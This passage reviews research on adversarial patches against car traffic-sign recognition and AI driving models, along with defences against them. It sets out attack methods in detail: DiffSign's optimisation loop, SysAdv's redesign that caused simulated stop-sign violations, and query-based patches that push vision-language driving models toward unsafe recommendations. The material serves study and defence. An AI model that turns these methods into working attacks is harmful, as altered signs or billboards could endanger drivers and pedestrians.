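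The table gives the number of successful attacks out of three runs.

| Attack and surrogate | Car 1, stop | Car 2, stop | Car 2, speed limit | Car 3, speed limit | Car 4, speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RP2, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, YOLO v5 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
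| FTE, Faster R-CNN | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the 30 combinations always worked and the other 28 always failed, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported average transfer rates of 18.9% for RP2, 46.1% for SIB and 89.8% for FTE, which average 51.6%. FTE had the highest reported rate but failed on every car, while RP2 had the lowest and worked on one. The two averages are not quite comparable, because the original papers counted video frames and Wang and colleagues counted drives.

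Three runs are weak evidence about any one combination, since an attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The 84 failures across the 28 failing combinations are much stronger evidence when taken together. If each combination had a true success rate of 5% and the runs were independent, the chance of all 84 runs failing would be about 1.3%.

The low speed probably made it harder to hide a sign from the car than it would be at normal road speeds. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. The slower car therefore has about six times as many frames to detect the sign in, and a single detection may be enough to make the car display it. The tests are better evidence that these cars can recognise altered signs than that they would do so at normal speeds.

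Car 2's stop sign function seems to have been unusually vulnerable. Wang and colleagues suggest that its maker may have made detection stricter to avoid false alarms, or may be using an older model. They did not test a stop sign with plain stickers of the same size, so part of the effect may come from covering the sign. But the particular pattern probably mattered too, because four of the six altered stop signs did not fool the same car, including those with RP2 and SIB patterns computed on the other surrogate.

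Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure is too high because it includes the sales of all five brands whose models they name, although they tested only four of those models and included the fifth to protect the makers' anonymity. If the untested model were the Toyota, the other four brands would account for only about 19%. They also treat one model as representative of every car its brand sold.

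### Cars that remember a sign

To find out why so few attacks worked, the researchers tested how long each car keeps a sign in memory. They parked the car, placed a sign in its view for one or three seconds, and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been and watched the display. They repeated each version three times.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory every time, even when they had detected it for only one second and then waited for a minute. They displayed a stored speed limit as they passed the sign's former position, and displayed a stored stop sign until they had passed that position. This spatial memorisation lasts much longer than the object tracking that researchers usually consider, which drops an object within about three seconds of last detecting it. Car 1 had dropped the stop sign after 20 seconds, the shortest wait in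 the test.

Wang and colleagues consider memorisation a possible major reason for the failed attacks, but it cannot be the only one. All six attacks failed on Car 1, which does not memorise stop signs, while both successful attacks were on Car 2, which does. The scoring may explain part of this, because an attack counted as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any point during its approach, which does not require a long memory. Car 1 must still have detected each altered sign at least once, so none of the six patterns fully fooled its detector.

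### Why hiding is harder than appearing

Suppose a car can detect an ordinary sign over the last d metres of its approach, drives at speed v, and must see a sign for t seconds to memorise it. It covers v · t metres in that time, so the approach contains m = d/(v · t) stretches in which it could memorise the sign. A hiding attack must succeed in all of them. If fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, its chance of success over the whole approach is

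hiding = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

An appearing attack needs only one success, so its chance of success is one minus the chance that it fails in every stretch:

appearing = 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

Wang and colleagues call these measures SysHA and SysAA. The table shows the results for five stretches with the same success rate in each.

| Success rate in each stretch | Hiding succeeds | Appearing succeeds | Difference in percentage points |
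|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41.0% | 41.0 |
| 50% | 3.1% | 96.9% | 93.8 |
| 90% | 59.0% | 99.999% | 41.0 |
| 99% | 95.1% | 100% | 4.9 |

The difference is largest at 50% and shrinks towards either end. The 93.8 points that Wang and colleagues emphasise are therefore the maximum for five stretches, while the maximum for two is 50 points. If an attacker can hide a sign 99% of the time in each stretch, the car's memory only slightly reduces the attack's success.

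Multiplying the rates also assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next. Suppose a pattern worked throughout the approach in one kind of light and never in another, and both kinds were equally common. Hiding and appearing attacks would then each succeed half the time. Real attacks probably fall between this case and full independence, so the formulas may exaggerate the difference between hiding and appearing.

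Experiments usually measure success in fixed distance ranges instead of stretches of length v · t. With n equal ranges, Wang and colleagues therefore calculate

SysHA = (f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ)^(m/n)

RP2 was tested against YOLO v2, the detector used to compute the attack, in six ranges of five metres. Its success rates, from nearest to farthest, were 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100%. They average 56.8%, but their product is 0.65%. At 30 mph, a car that needs one second to memorise a sign covers the 30 metres in about 2.2 such intervals. Raising the product to the resulting exponent of 0.37 gives a SysHA of about 15%. If the car needs only half a second, SysHA falls to about 2%. Wang and colleagues average over three speeds and over memorisation times from 0.05 to 1 second, which gives 6.6%.

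The 56.8% figure was misleading even before memory was considered. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, reports the same RP2 rates together with a control. The table shows the percentage of video frames in which YOLO v2 missed each sign.

| Distance | Sign with RP2 pattern | Ordinary sign |
|---|---|---|
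| Under 5 m | 41.8% | 0% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 0% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28.7% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |

On average, YOLO v2 missed the ordinary sign in 49.6% of frames, so the pattern added only about 7 percentage points to the miss rate. The pattern made a clear difference only within 10 metres. The detector could not find even an ordinary stop sign beyond 20 metres, where the attack seemed almost perfect.

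The other white-box results also fell when Wang and colleagues applied the new measure, from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB and from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE. The three attacks' average rates on six models not used to compute the patterns fell from 36–43% to 11–14.5%.

The measure has the opposite effect on appearing attacks. In the white-box test, SIB's hiding attack had about three times the per-frame success rate of its appearing attack, but over the whole approach the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. Zhao and colleagues designed a nested poster to work at several distances. Combined with RP2, nesting raised the average per-frame success rate by 22 percentage points, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked at some point in almost every approach.

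Wang and colleagues calculated these appearing rates from tests on detectors. They did not try appearing attacks on the four cars, though another team later tried one on two cars.

The outcome of a misclassification attack such as McAfee's depends on whether a new reading replaces the stored one. Suppose a camera reads a speed limit as 85 from far away and as 35 close up. The car will display 85 if it keeps the first reading and 35 if it updates. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

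### Whether a missed stop sign leads to a violation

A display can still be correct if the car detects a sign just before passing it, but a car that has to stop by itself needs to detect the sign earlier. The 2023 study by Wang and colleagues examined automatic stopping in a driving simulator.

Researchers printed full-size altered stop signs, put them beside a real road, and filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres. They ran four detectors on the videos to measure the detection rate for each distance range. A simulator then kept or dropped its own stop sign detections at random to match these rates. The remaining detections went to a tracker, a route planner and a speed controller, which together drove the simulated car. A run counted as a violation if the car crossed the stop line.

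The team tested five pairings of attack and detector at 25, 30 and 35 mph, with ten runs at each speed. None caused a violation, although the attacks hid the sign in up to 71% of frames. The tracker always registered the sign before the car reached its minimum braking distance.

The braking distance is v²/(2a), where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. Under hard braking at 6 m/s², it is about 10 metres at 25 mph, 15 metres at 30 mph and 20 metres at 35 mph. With the SIB attack at 30 mph, YOLO v3 detected the sign in 90% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. The attack worked better farther away, but by 15 metres YOLO v3 had detected the sign often enough for the car to stop.

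Whether an attack causes a violation depends on how the car tracks objects and brakes. A tracker registers a sign after a set number of consecutive detections and drops it after a set number of consecutive misses. When Wang and colleagues varied these numbers and the braking for FTE at 35 mph, the published attack caused violations in 18% of runs on average. It caused none when the car braked hard, but up to half of runs ended in a violation when the car braked at 3.4 m/s². At that deceleration, the car needs 36 metres to stop, and the attack hid the sign in every frame taken from 35 to 40 metres away.

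Dropping detections at random may also produce too few violations. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 60% of frames and the tracker discards the sign after six consecutive misses. If frames are independent, the chance of missing the sign in any given six consecutive frames is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. In real video, neighbouring frames look alike, so misses tend to cluster and long gaps are more likely.

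The researchers then redesigned the attacks to cause violations, a method they call SysAdv. They first changed how often the optimisation uses each sign size. As a car approaches at constant speed, a sign appears small for much longer than it appears large, and the frequency of a size s in pixels is proportional to 1/s². Signs 30, 60 and 120 pixels wide should therefore appear in the ratio 16 to 4 to 1. Earlier attacks often drew sizes evenly from a range, and FTE drew large signs most of the time.

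SysAdv also optimises the pattern only for distances that affect whether the car stops. These range from the minimum braking distance, below which detection comes too late, to the farthest distance at which the detector can find an ordinary sign. The narrower range makes the pattern easier to optimise because it has to work at fewer sizes.

Using the more realistic sizes and limiting the distances together raised the violation rate from zero to an average of about 70% across six combinations of attack, detector and speed. Changing only the sizes raised it to about 20%, and limiting only the distances raised it to about 28%. With both changes, FTE against YOLO v5 caused a violation in all ten runs at 35 mph but in none at 25 mph. Adding a smoothness term raised the 25 mph rate to 10%. The slower car could wait to react until it was about 10 metres away, and the pattern was weak at close range.

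SysHA has a limitation as a measure of attacks on automatic braking. The redesigned FTE pattern has a SysHA of zero because it did not hide the sign at all between 5 and 10 metres, yet the simulated car ran the stop sign every time at 35 mph. SysHA suits a dashboard display, for which a late detection still counts. Automatic braking needs a detection before the car reaches its braking distance, so an attack has to hide the sign over fewer stretches of the approach.

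Wang and colleagues note that the redesigned attacks are white-box and that their effect on a real self-driving car is unclear. On production cars, 28 of the 30 combinations failed, which suggests that transfer would be a serious obstacle.

### Maps, other sensors and safety rules

A robotaxi has no driver to notice a missed stop sign, but many designs can check the camera against a map and other sensors. If the map contains the stop sign, the car can stop even when a patch hides the sign from its camera. Mobileye made a similar argument in its reply to McAfee, saying that autonomous vehicles would also use crowdsourced maps. A map is less useful against an appearing attack, because road crews put up real signs that are not on the map, and a car that ignored every unmapped sign would be dangerous.

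Mobileye's *When it comes to AV safety, experience counts* calls for independent information from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Lidar can show that a flat plate stands beside the road, and perhaps that it has eight sides, which would help when an attack hides a stop sign from the camera. It is much less useful for speed limit signs, since 35 and 85 mph signs have the same shape. Wang and colleagues (2023) suggest checking cameras against lidar, but say that this would make attacks harder without solving the underlying problem.

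The temporary signs on the parking roof could not have been on any map, so maps do not explain why the attacks on the four production cars failed. For the same reason, the tests do not show how much a map would help. For 12 of the 13 brands known to offer sign recognition, Wang and colleagues found no evidence in manuals or on official websites that the cars combine the camera with other sources.

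In the European Union, misread speed limits now matter in ordinary cars too. Since July 2024, Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 has required all new cars to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts the driver when the car exceeds the limit. The system may take the limit from road signs, map data or both. It must be active each time the car starts, but the driver can switch it off and can always exceed the limit.

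A false limit of 85 would therefore suppress a warning the driver should get, and a false limit of 20 would trigger needless warnings. Neither would make the car speed up unless the maker had connected the detected limit to cruise control, as Tesla had done. A system that uses both signs and maps could detect a conflict between them, but it would still need a rule for which to use.

UN Regulation No. 155, which the EU applies to new cars, requires manufacturers to assess the cybersecurity risks to each vehicle type, test their protections, and monitor and respond to attacks. Its annex of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. The regulation does not require a test with altered road signs or set a maximum success rate for such attacks, so a car can gain approval without being tested against adversarial patches.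 The United States does not apply the regulation.

No crash or traffic violation on a public road appears to have been attributed to an adversarial patch on a sign. In *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (Beene, 2020), McAfee's Steve Povolny called such an attack "quite improbable" until cars became truly autonomous. In most of the cars tested, a successful attack would only have removed a symbol from the dashboard, and few drivers would report that. To trace a crash to a patch, investigators would need to find the altered sign before someone removed it and determine what the car's camera had detected.

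## Patches that look like logos or graffiti and are read as signs

Most of the computed signs tested on production cars were meant to hide a real sign, and most of them failed. Making a car report a sign that isn't there, known as an appearing attack, should be easier because the car may store the sign after a single detection. The posters for these attacks used to be squares of coloured noise, which might make a passer-by suspicious. Since 2023, researchers have used text-to-image models to make posters that look like street art or logos but that detectors label as traffic signs.

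### Stop signs from a prompt alone

A text-to-image diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by a written prompt, until a picture appears. *Intriguing Properties of Diffusion Models* (Sato, Yue and colleagues, 2023) describes the natural denoising diffusion (NDD) attack, which keeps the words "stop sign" in the prompt but changes the features that people rely on to recognize one. The project page, *ndd attack*, lists prompts such as "blue square stop sign with 'hello' on it", with a checkerboard pattern added.

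The researchers used each of three models to generate 50 images for every combination of changes, then ran five detectors on the images. When the prompt changed only the text, the detectors found a stop sign in 82% of the images from DALL-E 2, 68% from Stable Diffusion 2 and 88% from DeepFloyd IF. When the prompt changed the shape, colour, text and pattern together, the rates were 6%, 28% and 32%.

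NDD is a borderline case of an adversarial patch because no algorithm optimises the picture against a detector. The attacker generates many pictures and keeps those that work. Sato and colleagues tested the attack on a Tesla Model 3. They chose 11 images with high detector scores, printed them on ordinary paper and held them in view of the car's windscreen camera. The car's display showed a stop sign for 8 of them (73%).

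The prints worked less reliably at different distances, and the researchers say the prints may not pose an immediate threat to fast-moving cars. *MAGIC* (2024) presents a later attack inspired by NDD and also describes practical obstacles to using it in the real world.

### How DiffSign computes a poster

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, added the missing optimisation. Their method, DiffSign, repeats these steps:

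1. Generate a picture with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from a prompt that replaces the sign's telltale features, for example a stop sign with a ghost painted on it.
2. Run the detector YOLO v5 on the picture. If it finds the target sign, crop the picture to that object. Otherwise, keep the whole picture. Without this step, the optimisation may create small signs in the background instead of turning the main object into one.
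3. Change the angle and other viewing conditions at random, paste the picture into a road scene and compute two losses.
4. Pass the gradient back to the generator's starting noise and adjust the noise slightly.

The detection loss measures how far the detector is from reporting the sign:

L_d = (1/k) · Σⱼ max(0, T − Pⱼ)²

Pⱼ is the target sign's score in box j, T is the detector's confidence threshold, and the sum runs over the k boxes that best overlap the pasted picture. If T is 0.5, boxes with scores of 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 add 0, 0.01 and 0.16 to the sum. The box furthest below the threshold therefore has the most influence on the optimisation, and raising the score of a box that has already passed the threshold doesn't reduce the sum.

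The similarity loss keeps the picture close to what the attacker wants people to see:

L_s = 1 − cos(E(picture), E(masked prompt))

The masked prompt contains only the replacement features, such as the ghost, and leaves out the words that describe the real sign. E is the CLIP embedding of the picture or text. The total loss is L_s + λ · L_d, where λ weights the detection loss.

In digital tests, the stop sign attack succeeded in 82.2% of cases with both the detection and similarity losses, but in only 0.9% without the detection loss. Without the similarity loss it succeeded in 88.6%, but the pictures often contained the word "STOP", so they were closer to ordinary stop signs than to disguised ones. Using all the boxes instead of the best-overlapping ones cut the success rate to 19.2%.

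An exact gradient for the starting noise would have to pass back through every denoising step, which is expensive. DiffSign uses a shortcut based on the formula that relates a noisy picture X_t to the finished picture X₀:

X_t = √α_t · X₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here ε is noise and α_t is a number that falls towards zero as the noise increases. If ε stays fixed, changing the starting noise X_T by one unit changes the finished picture by 1/√α_T units. The gradient is therefore

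∇L(X_T) = (1/√α_T) · ∇L(X₀)

If α_T is 0.01, for example, the algorithm computes the gradient for the finished picture and multiplies it by 10. This replaces the whole chain of steps with one multiplication, but it is a rough approximation because the generator's estimate of the noise changes with X_T. The algorithm also adjusts the embedding of an empty prompt that the generator uses alongside the real prompt. Computing a poster takes 27 minutes, compared with 47 for SIB and 63 for FTE, two earlier attacks that adjust pixels directly.

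The generator produces American stop signs well but Chinese speed limit signs poorly, and for those the attack succeeded in only 14.6% of cases. Ma and colleagues then started from a picture of a real 5 km/h sign, worked backwards to the noise that would generate it, and replaced the number in the prompt with something else, such as a robot. This raised the success rate to 82.5%, but a poster made this way may keep more of the real sign's appearance.

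### Outdoor tests and other detectors

The researchers printed posters 60 cm wide and filmed them from up to 30 metres away, at several angles and in three kinds of light. The table shows the share of video frames in which YOLO v5, the detector used to compute the posters, reported the target sign.

| Target sign | Sunny | Cloudy | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 85.4% | 74.7% | 47.8% |
| 5 km/h speed limit | 97.7% | 98.8% | 96.6% |

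The overall rate was 83.3%, but the stop sign posters averaged about 69% and the speed limit posters about 98%. At night, the stop sign posters failed mostly at longer distances.

The posters also transferred well. In sunlight and viewed from the front, the stop sign poster worked in 64% of frames on YOLO v4, 81% on YOLO v11 and at least 94% on four other detectors. Long distances lowered the YOLO v4 result, with the poster working in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. As with GenAP's face patches, searching inside a generator may help by ruling out patterns that work only on the surrogate, though Ma and colleagues say they do not yet understand why their posters transfer so well.

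In 1,000 digital scenes, DiffSign succeeded in 82.7% of cases, averaged over eight detectors. Of the earlier attacks, NDD without the word "STOP" succeeded in 15.3% and SIB in 17.0%. On YOLO v3, the detector used to compute the SIB posters, SIB succeeded in 98.6% of cases and DiffSign in 92.8%. On the other seven detectors, SIB averaged only about 5%.

This comparison is reasonable for an attacker who does not know the target model, but it tests SIB with only one surrogate. SIB's hiding patterns had transferred far better from Faster R-CNN, so its posters might have transferred better from it too. NDD's low rate also seems less surprising because Ma and colleagues shrank the pictures to between 60 and 150 pixels across before pasting them into scenes, while Sato and colleagues had tested the generated images directly.

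### Two cars and a simulated stop

Ma and colleagues then drove two production cars from leading brands past the posters, with ten runs per scenario. They placed the posters either straight ahead or to the side, and a person in the back seat watched the displays. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory of the sign. A 5 km/h limit or a "Children Crossing" warning appeared in 97% of all runs. The paper doesn't give the total number of runs, but 29 successes in 30 would match this figure.

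This is far better than the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues measured for hiding attacks on four cars, partly because the goal is easier. Ma and colleagues did not report driving the cars past SIB or NDD posters, so the test does not show how much better DiffSign is than older appearing attacks on a real car. The test also lacks an unoptimised control poster with the same outline and colours.

The tests covered two cars and two sign types on one sunny afternoon. The researchers did not try the stop sign posters, which had done worse outdoors, on either car. The results show that the method can fool some commercial systems, but not how many.

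A false symbol on a display is less serious than a false stop, so the researchers also tested the stop sign posters in a driving simulator. The simulated car stopped in all ten runs with DiffSign and in none with SIB or either version of NDD. The researchers attribute this difference to detection distance. In outdoor video, YOLO v3 detected the DiffSign poster from as far as 30 metres but the SIB poster only from about 15, even though SIB was computed on that detector. A detection close to the sign may come too late to affect the car's plan. With only ten runs, DiffSign's true success rate could be as low as about 69%, but the gap between the attacks is too large to be chance.

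### How the posters look to people

In an online-style survey, 121 people judged whether each picture contained a real sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life.

| Picture | Took it for a real sign | Thought it likely in daily life |
|---|---|---|
| Real sign | 90% | Not reported |
| DiffSign | 21% | 41% |
| NDD without the word "STOP" | 26% | 18% |
| NDD with the word "STOP" | 68% | 63% |
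| SIB | 21% | 12% |
| FTE | Not reported | 14% |

DiffSign was no better than SIB at avoiding resemblance to a real sign, but more people found its pictures ordinary, perhaps because they contained things like pandas. Still, 59% did not think the pictures likely in daily life, and about one in five mistook them for real signs. The study did not test drivers on a road, who have only a few seconds to look but may also pay less attention to a picture on a wall.

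### What shape, colour and text contribute

A poster can fool a detector without fooling people because detectors and people rely on different parts of the sign. Ma and colleagues measured this by changing one feature of the stop sign at a time. They made three pictures for each kind of prompt, checked that only the intended feature had changed, and showed the pictures to 100 people.

| Changed feature | People who recognised a stop sign | Pictures detected as a stop sign |
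|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

Of the four features, changing the text affected people's recognition the most and the detector's the least. Changing the shape reduced detection the most, but the detector still found a stop sign in most of those pictures. The earlier study by Sato and colleagues found a similar pattern. Among 82 people, only 7% saw a stop sign in pictures with altered text, compared with 19% for altered shape. The detectors found a stop sign in 79% of images with altered text and 63% of those with altered shape, averaged over the three generators.

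The training data may explain this. COCO, the dataset used to train these stop sign detectors, has no other class of road sign. A detector can do well on it without using the text, because it never has to tell a red octagon marked "STOP" from one marked "HELLO". People know that the word gives the instruction, so one possible defence is to check the text before accepting a stop sign.

The human figures need some caution because, according to Ma and colleagues, both studies asked whether the image contained a "real" sign. Someone who recognised a blue square as an imitation stop sign could truthfully answer no. In Sato's study, only 65% of participants said yes to photos of real stop signs, so some of the "no" answers were not caused by altered features.

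Sato and colleagues also tested whether the generated pictures contain non-robust features, patterns that help a model predict the class but mean nothing to people. They trained one classifier on ordinary images and another on images processed to remove such patterns. Both recognised 93% of ordinary generated stop signs. When the prompt changed all four features of the sign, the classifier trained on ordinary images still recognised 78%, while the one trained on processed images recognised 61%.

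The gap suggests that non-robust features explain some of the result, but they do not explain all of it. For DeepFloyd IF, the second classifier still recognised 92% of the altered signs. Those images may have kept visible traces of the original, since a generator does not always follow its prompt.

### Patches around the edge of a real sign

DiffSign creates a sign where there is none. *The Outline of Deception* alters only the border of a real sign, leaving the number or symbol that drivers look at uncovered. Any misclassification counts as a success for its method, TSEP.

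Software traces the sign's outline and creates a ring 4% as wide as the image's shorter side. The ring covers less than 10% of the image on average. A neural network then fills the ring with a pattern that lowers the classifier's output for the correct sign, averaged over four random changes of angle, size and light. Other loss terms match the ring's colour and texture to its surroundings.

The algorithm gives priority to colour, because matching the texture does little good while the colour is obviously wrong. It multiplies the texture terms by

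g = 1 / (1 + e^(−4 · (12 − ΔE)))

where ΔE measures how different the colours look to a person. If ΔE is 13, the texture terms get 2% of their full weight. At 12 they get 50%, and at 11 they get 98%.

In digital tests on 265 images, the best success rates on four classifiers ranged from 80% to 92%. The researchers then printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, at angles of up to 15 degrees to either side. The attack succeeded against the classifier used to compute it in 78.3% of photos, and against three others in 43% to 52%. All four classifiers had read the unaltered prints correctly, so printing alone does not explain the errors.

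The attacks succeeded less often as distance increased, and the distances tested were short. A sign 21 cm wide at 1.5 metres looks about as large as a 60 cm sign at 4.3 metres, which a moving car would pass almost immediately. The researchers also cropped the photos and tested classifiers but not detectors.

The claim that people would not notice the ring is also untested. The paper relies on image similarity scores, but on one of them a conspicuous square patch from the 2017 method scored 0.959 and TSEP scored 0.929. The square patch probably scored well because it left the rest of the image unchanged, so the score is weak evidence of whether a driver would notice a patch.

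### Driving systems without a separate sign reader

Some newer driving systems work without a separate sign detector. Vision-language models describe the scene in words and recommend an action, while end-to-end planners turn camera images directly into a path. Three studies from 2026 tested patches on such systems, but only in simulators or recorded scenes, and none of the patches were disguised as signs.

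In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three models, Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, by placing patches on advertising spaces in the CARLA driving simulator. In one scene, a one-square-metre patch hung on a bus shelter while a car approached a pedestrian at 30 km/h. In the other, a two-square-metre patch on a billboard was meant to make a car on a highway turn towards a concrete barrier.

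The attack needs only the models' answers. In each round, it draws 20 random patterns and tests the patch with each one added and then subtracted. If adding a pattern works better than subtracting it, the attack shifts the patch toward that pattern. The loss compares the meaning of the model's answer with a target sentence, such as one telling the driver to accelerate because the road is clear. With 40 queries a round and 150 rounds, each patch takes about 6,000 queries.

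Across the two scenes, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5% to 76.0% of frames with the patch and in 3.8% to 6.3% without it. The patches also made the models mention the pedestrian less often. Dolphins' rate fell from 92% of frames to 21%, and LeapVAD's fell from 95% to 48%.

These effects are large, but the success rates count recommendations rather than collisions. The comparison scenes also had no patch, rather than an ordinary advert, so they do not isolate the effect of the computed pattern. The paper's average of 7.8 consecutive successes for LeapVAD on the highway is hard to reconcile with its stated rate of two frames per second. At 85 km/h, a car covers the 80 metres from which the billboard is visible in 3.4 seconds, enough for about seven frames.

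*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, measured how well patches transfer between models. Patches computed on one model produced the unsafe recommendation in 58% to 74% of frames on the other two, with five simulated trials for each combination. At the crosswalk, the patch computed on LeapVAD worked slightly better on OmniDrive (72.1%) than on LeapVAD itself (71.7%). Transfer this strong is unusual for patches and needs confirmation with printed patches on a road. The group's two studies also report different success rates on OmniDrive for the same crosswalk scene, 71.8% and 84.4%.

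Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four end-to-end planners that score a fixed list of possible paths and choose the highest-scoring one. If a safe path scores 2.1 and a dangerous one 2.0, the attack only has to shift the difference by a little over 0.1. Because choosing the highest score provides no useful gradient, the attack averages all the paths, weighted by score, and pushes this average towards drifting sideways, braking suddenly or driving forward regardless of traffic.

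The worst results, collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios, come from faint digital changes to the front camera's image, which require access to the camera feed and a new calculation for every frame. The patch attack used one pattern for all scenes, pasted onto other vehicles in recorded images to cover half of each vehicle's bounding box. It was much weaker, lowering the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, even though the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

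## Defences tested against patches on faces and signs

Adversarial glasses and stop sign stickers target different models, but both put strong colours on a small part of the image. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) designed one defence for both and tested it with white-box attacks in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. This is a demanding test because many defences that stop existing patches fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and computes a new patch to get past it.

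### Why training on faint changes helps little

The standard way to harden a model is adversarial training, which attacks the model while it learns and trains it to answer correctly anyway:

θ̂ = arg min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The inner step searches for the change δ to image x that most increases the loss, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Normally δ is a faint change, kept within the limit ε.

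Under strong attacks with simulated eyeglass frames, the best model trained this way recognised fewer than 40% of the photos, and its accuracy on ordinary photos was below 70%. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It did worse, with accuracy below 20%.

Wu and colleagues considered whether training on faint changes protects poorly against patches because faint changes are too hard to learn to resist, or because they are the wrong preparation for patches. The evidence favours the second explanation. A sign classifier trained with ε = 16 still read 87% of signs correctly after a faint attack of 8 levels, compared with 25% for an ordinary classifier, but it recognised only 42.5% of stop signs with optimised stickers.

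The total amount of change doesn't explain the difference. In a 32 by 32 pixel image, changing every pixel by 16 levels adds up to 16,384 levels per colour channel. A 7 by 7 pixel sticker adds less, at most 12,495 levels even if every pixel goes from black to white, but the network has never trained on a change of more than 16 levels at any one pixel.

### Training on optimised rectangles

Wu and colleagues kept the training method but replaced the faint change with a rectangle that can have any colours and any position. Optimising a pattern separately at every position would take too long, so they split the search into two steps:

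1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Keep the rectangle there and optimise its colours with the gradient, usually for 30 or 50 steps.

The model then trains on the resulting image with the correct label. A 100 by 50 pixel rectangle fits in 875 positions on a 224 by 224 pixel face image if it moves five pixels at a time, and testing each position requires a run of the network. A faster version adds up the squared gradients inside each possible rectangle and tests only the 30 positions with the highest totals.

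The rectangles covered about 10% of each face image and 5% of each sign image. They were shaped differently from glasses and the usual sticker layout, so the tests show whether the training also works against other shapes. The table gives the share of signs classified correctly. The last two columns cover 40 images of stop signs, and the sticker attack ran for 1,000 steps.

| Training | All sign types, no attack | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs with stickers |
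|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.7% | 100% | 25% |
| Faint changes | 97.0% | 97.5% | 42.5% |
| Random noise, with smoothing | 98.2% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.5% | 100% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.8% | 100% | 84% |

Rectangle training protected the stop signs well, but the version with the full search misread 7.5% of ordinary signs, compared with 1.3% before the training. Assuming the gains and losses applied to the same signs, this version would reduce total errors only if at least about one sign in twelve carried an attack. A missed stop sign is more dangerous than most other errors, so a carmaker might still accept the extra errors, or prefer the faster search, which reduced accuracy on ordinary signs less.

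Rectangle training also made the face classifier much more robust to glasses. Tong and colleagues later reported an improvement of 80%. The defence worked against square patches up to twice the size of its training rectangles, but not much larger. When a patch covered 10% of the face image, the ordinary classifier's accuracy was 41% and the retrained one's was 98%. At 20% coverage the figures were 10% and 81%, and at 25% they were 6% and 24%.

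All these attacks were digital, so printed versions would probably do worse.

### The same defence on other faces and accessories

In *FACESEC*, Tong and colleagues applied rectangle training to five face classifiers, each built to recognise a fixed list of 100 people. They attacked the classifiers with glasses, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask printed with a 16-by-8 grid of coloured blocks. The blocks are large because coarse fabric cannot reproduce fine detail.

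The face mask still succeeded on more than 70% of photos against four of the five classifiers. VGGFace, which Wu and colleagues had used, stayed above 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. With FaceNet, retraining cut the mask's success rate from 100% to 24% but helped much less against glasses and stickers.

A mask covers more of the face than the training rectangles did, which may partly explain its success. But the larger coverage cannot explain why FaceNet resisted the mask better than it resisted the smaller glasses. A good result for one network and one accessory is therefore weak evidence about any other combination. Kilany and Mahfouz similarly note in their survey of face verification that defences against specific attacks remain vulnerable to others.

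These tests also leave out systems that compare embeddings, which are more common in real products. Cohen and Sharif's infrared study did include one such model trained to resist patches, and printed frames still fooled it in some photos.

### How PatchCleanser guarantees an answer

Unlike adversarial training, a certified defence can rule out stronger attacks that nobody has tried yet, for patches up to a stated size. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) obtains this guarantee by masking parts of the image. A mask that hides the whole patch removes the attacker's influence, but the defender does not know where the patch is.

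PatchCleanser therefore uses a set of masks in which at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is. For an image of 10 by 10 pixels and a patch of 2 by 2, nine masks of 4 by 4 are enough, in three rows of three, with each mask starting three pixels after the last. Neighbouring masks overlap by one pixel, so a patch that crosses the edge of one mask still fits inside another. In general, a mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide, where p is the patch's width and s is the step between masks, which here gives 2 + 3 − 1 = 4.

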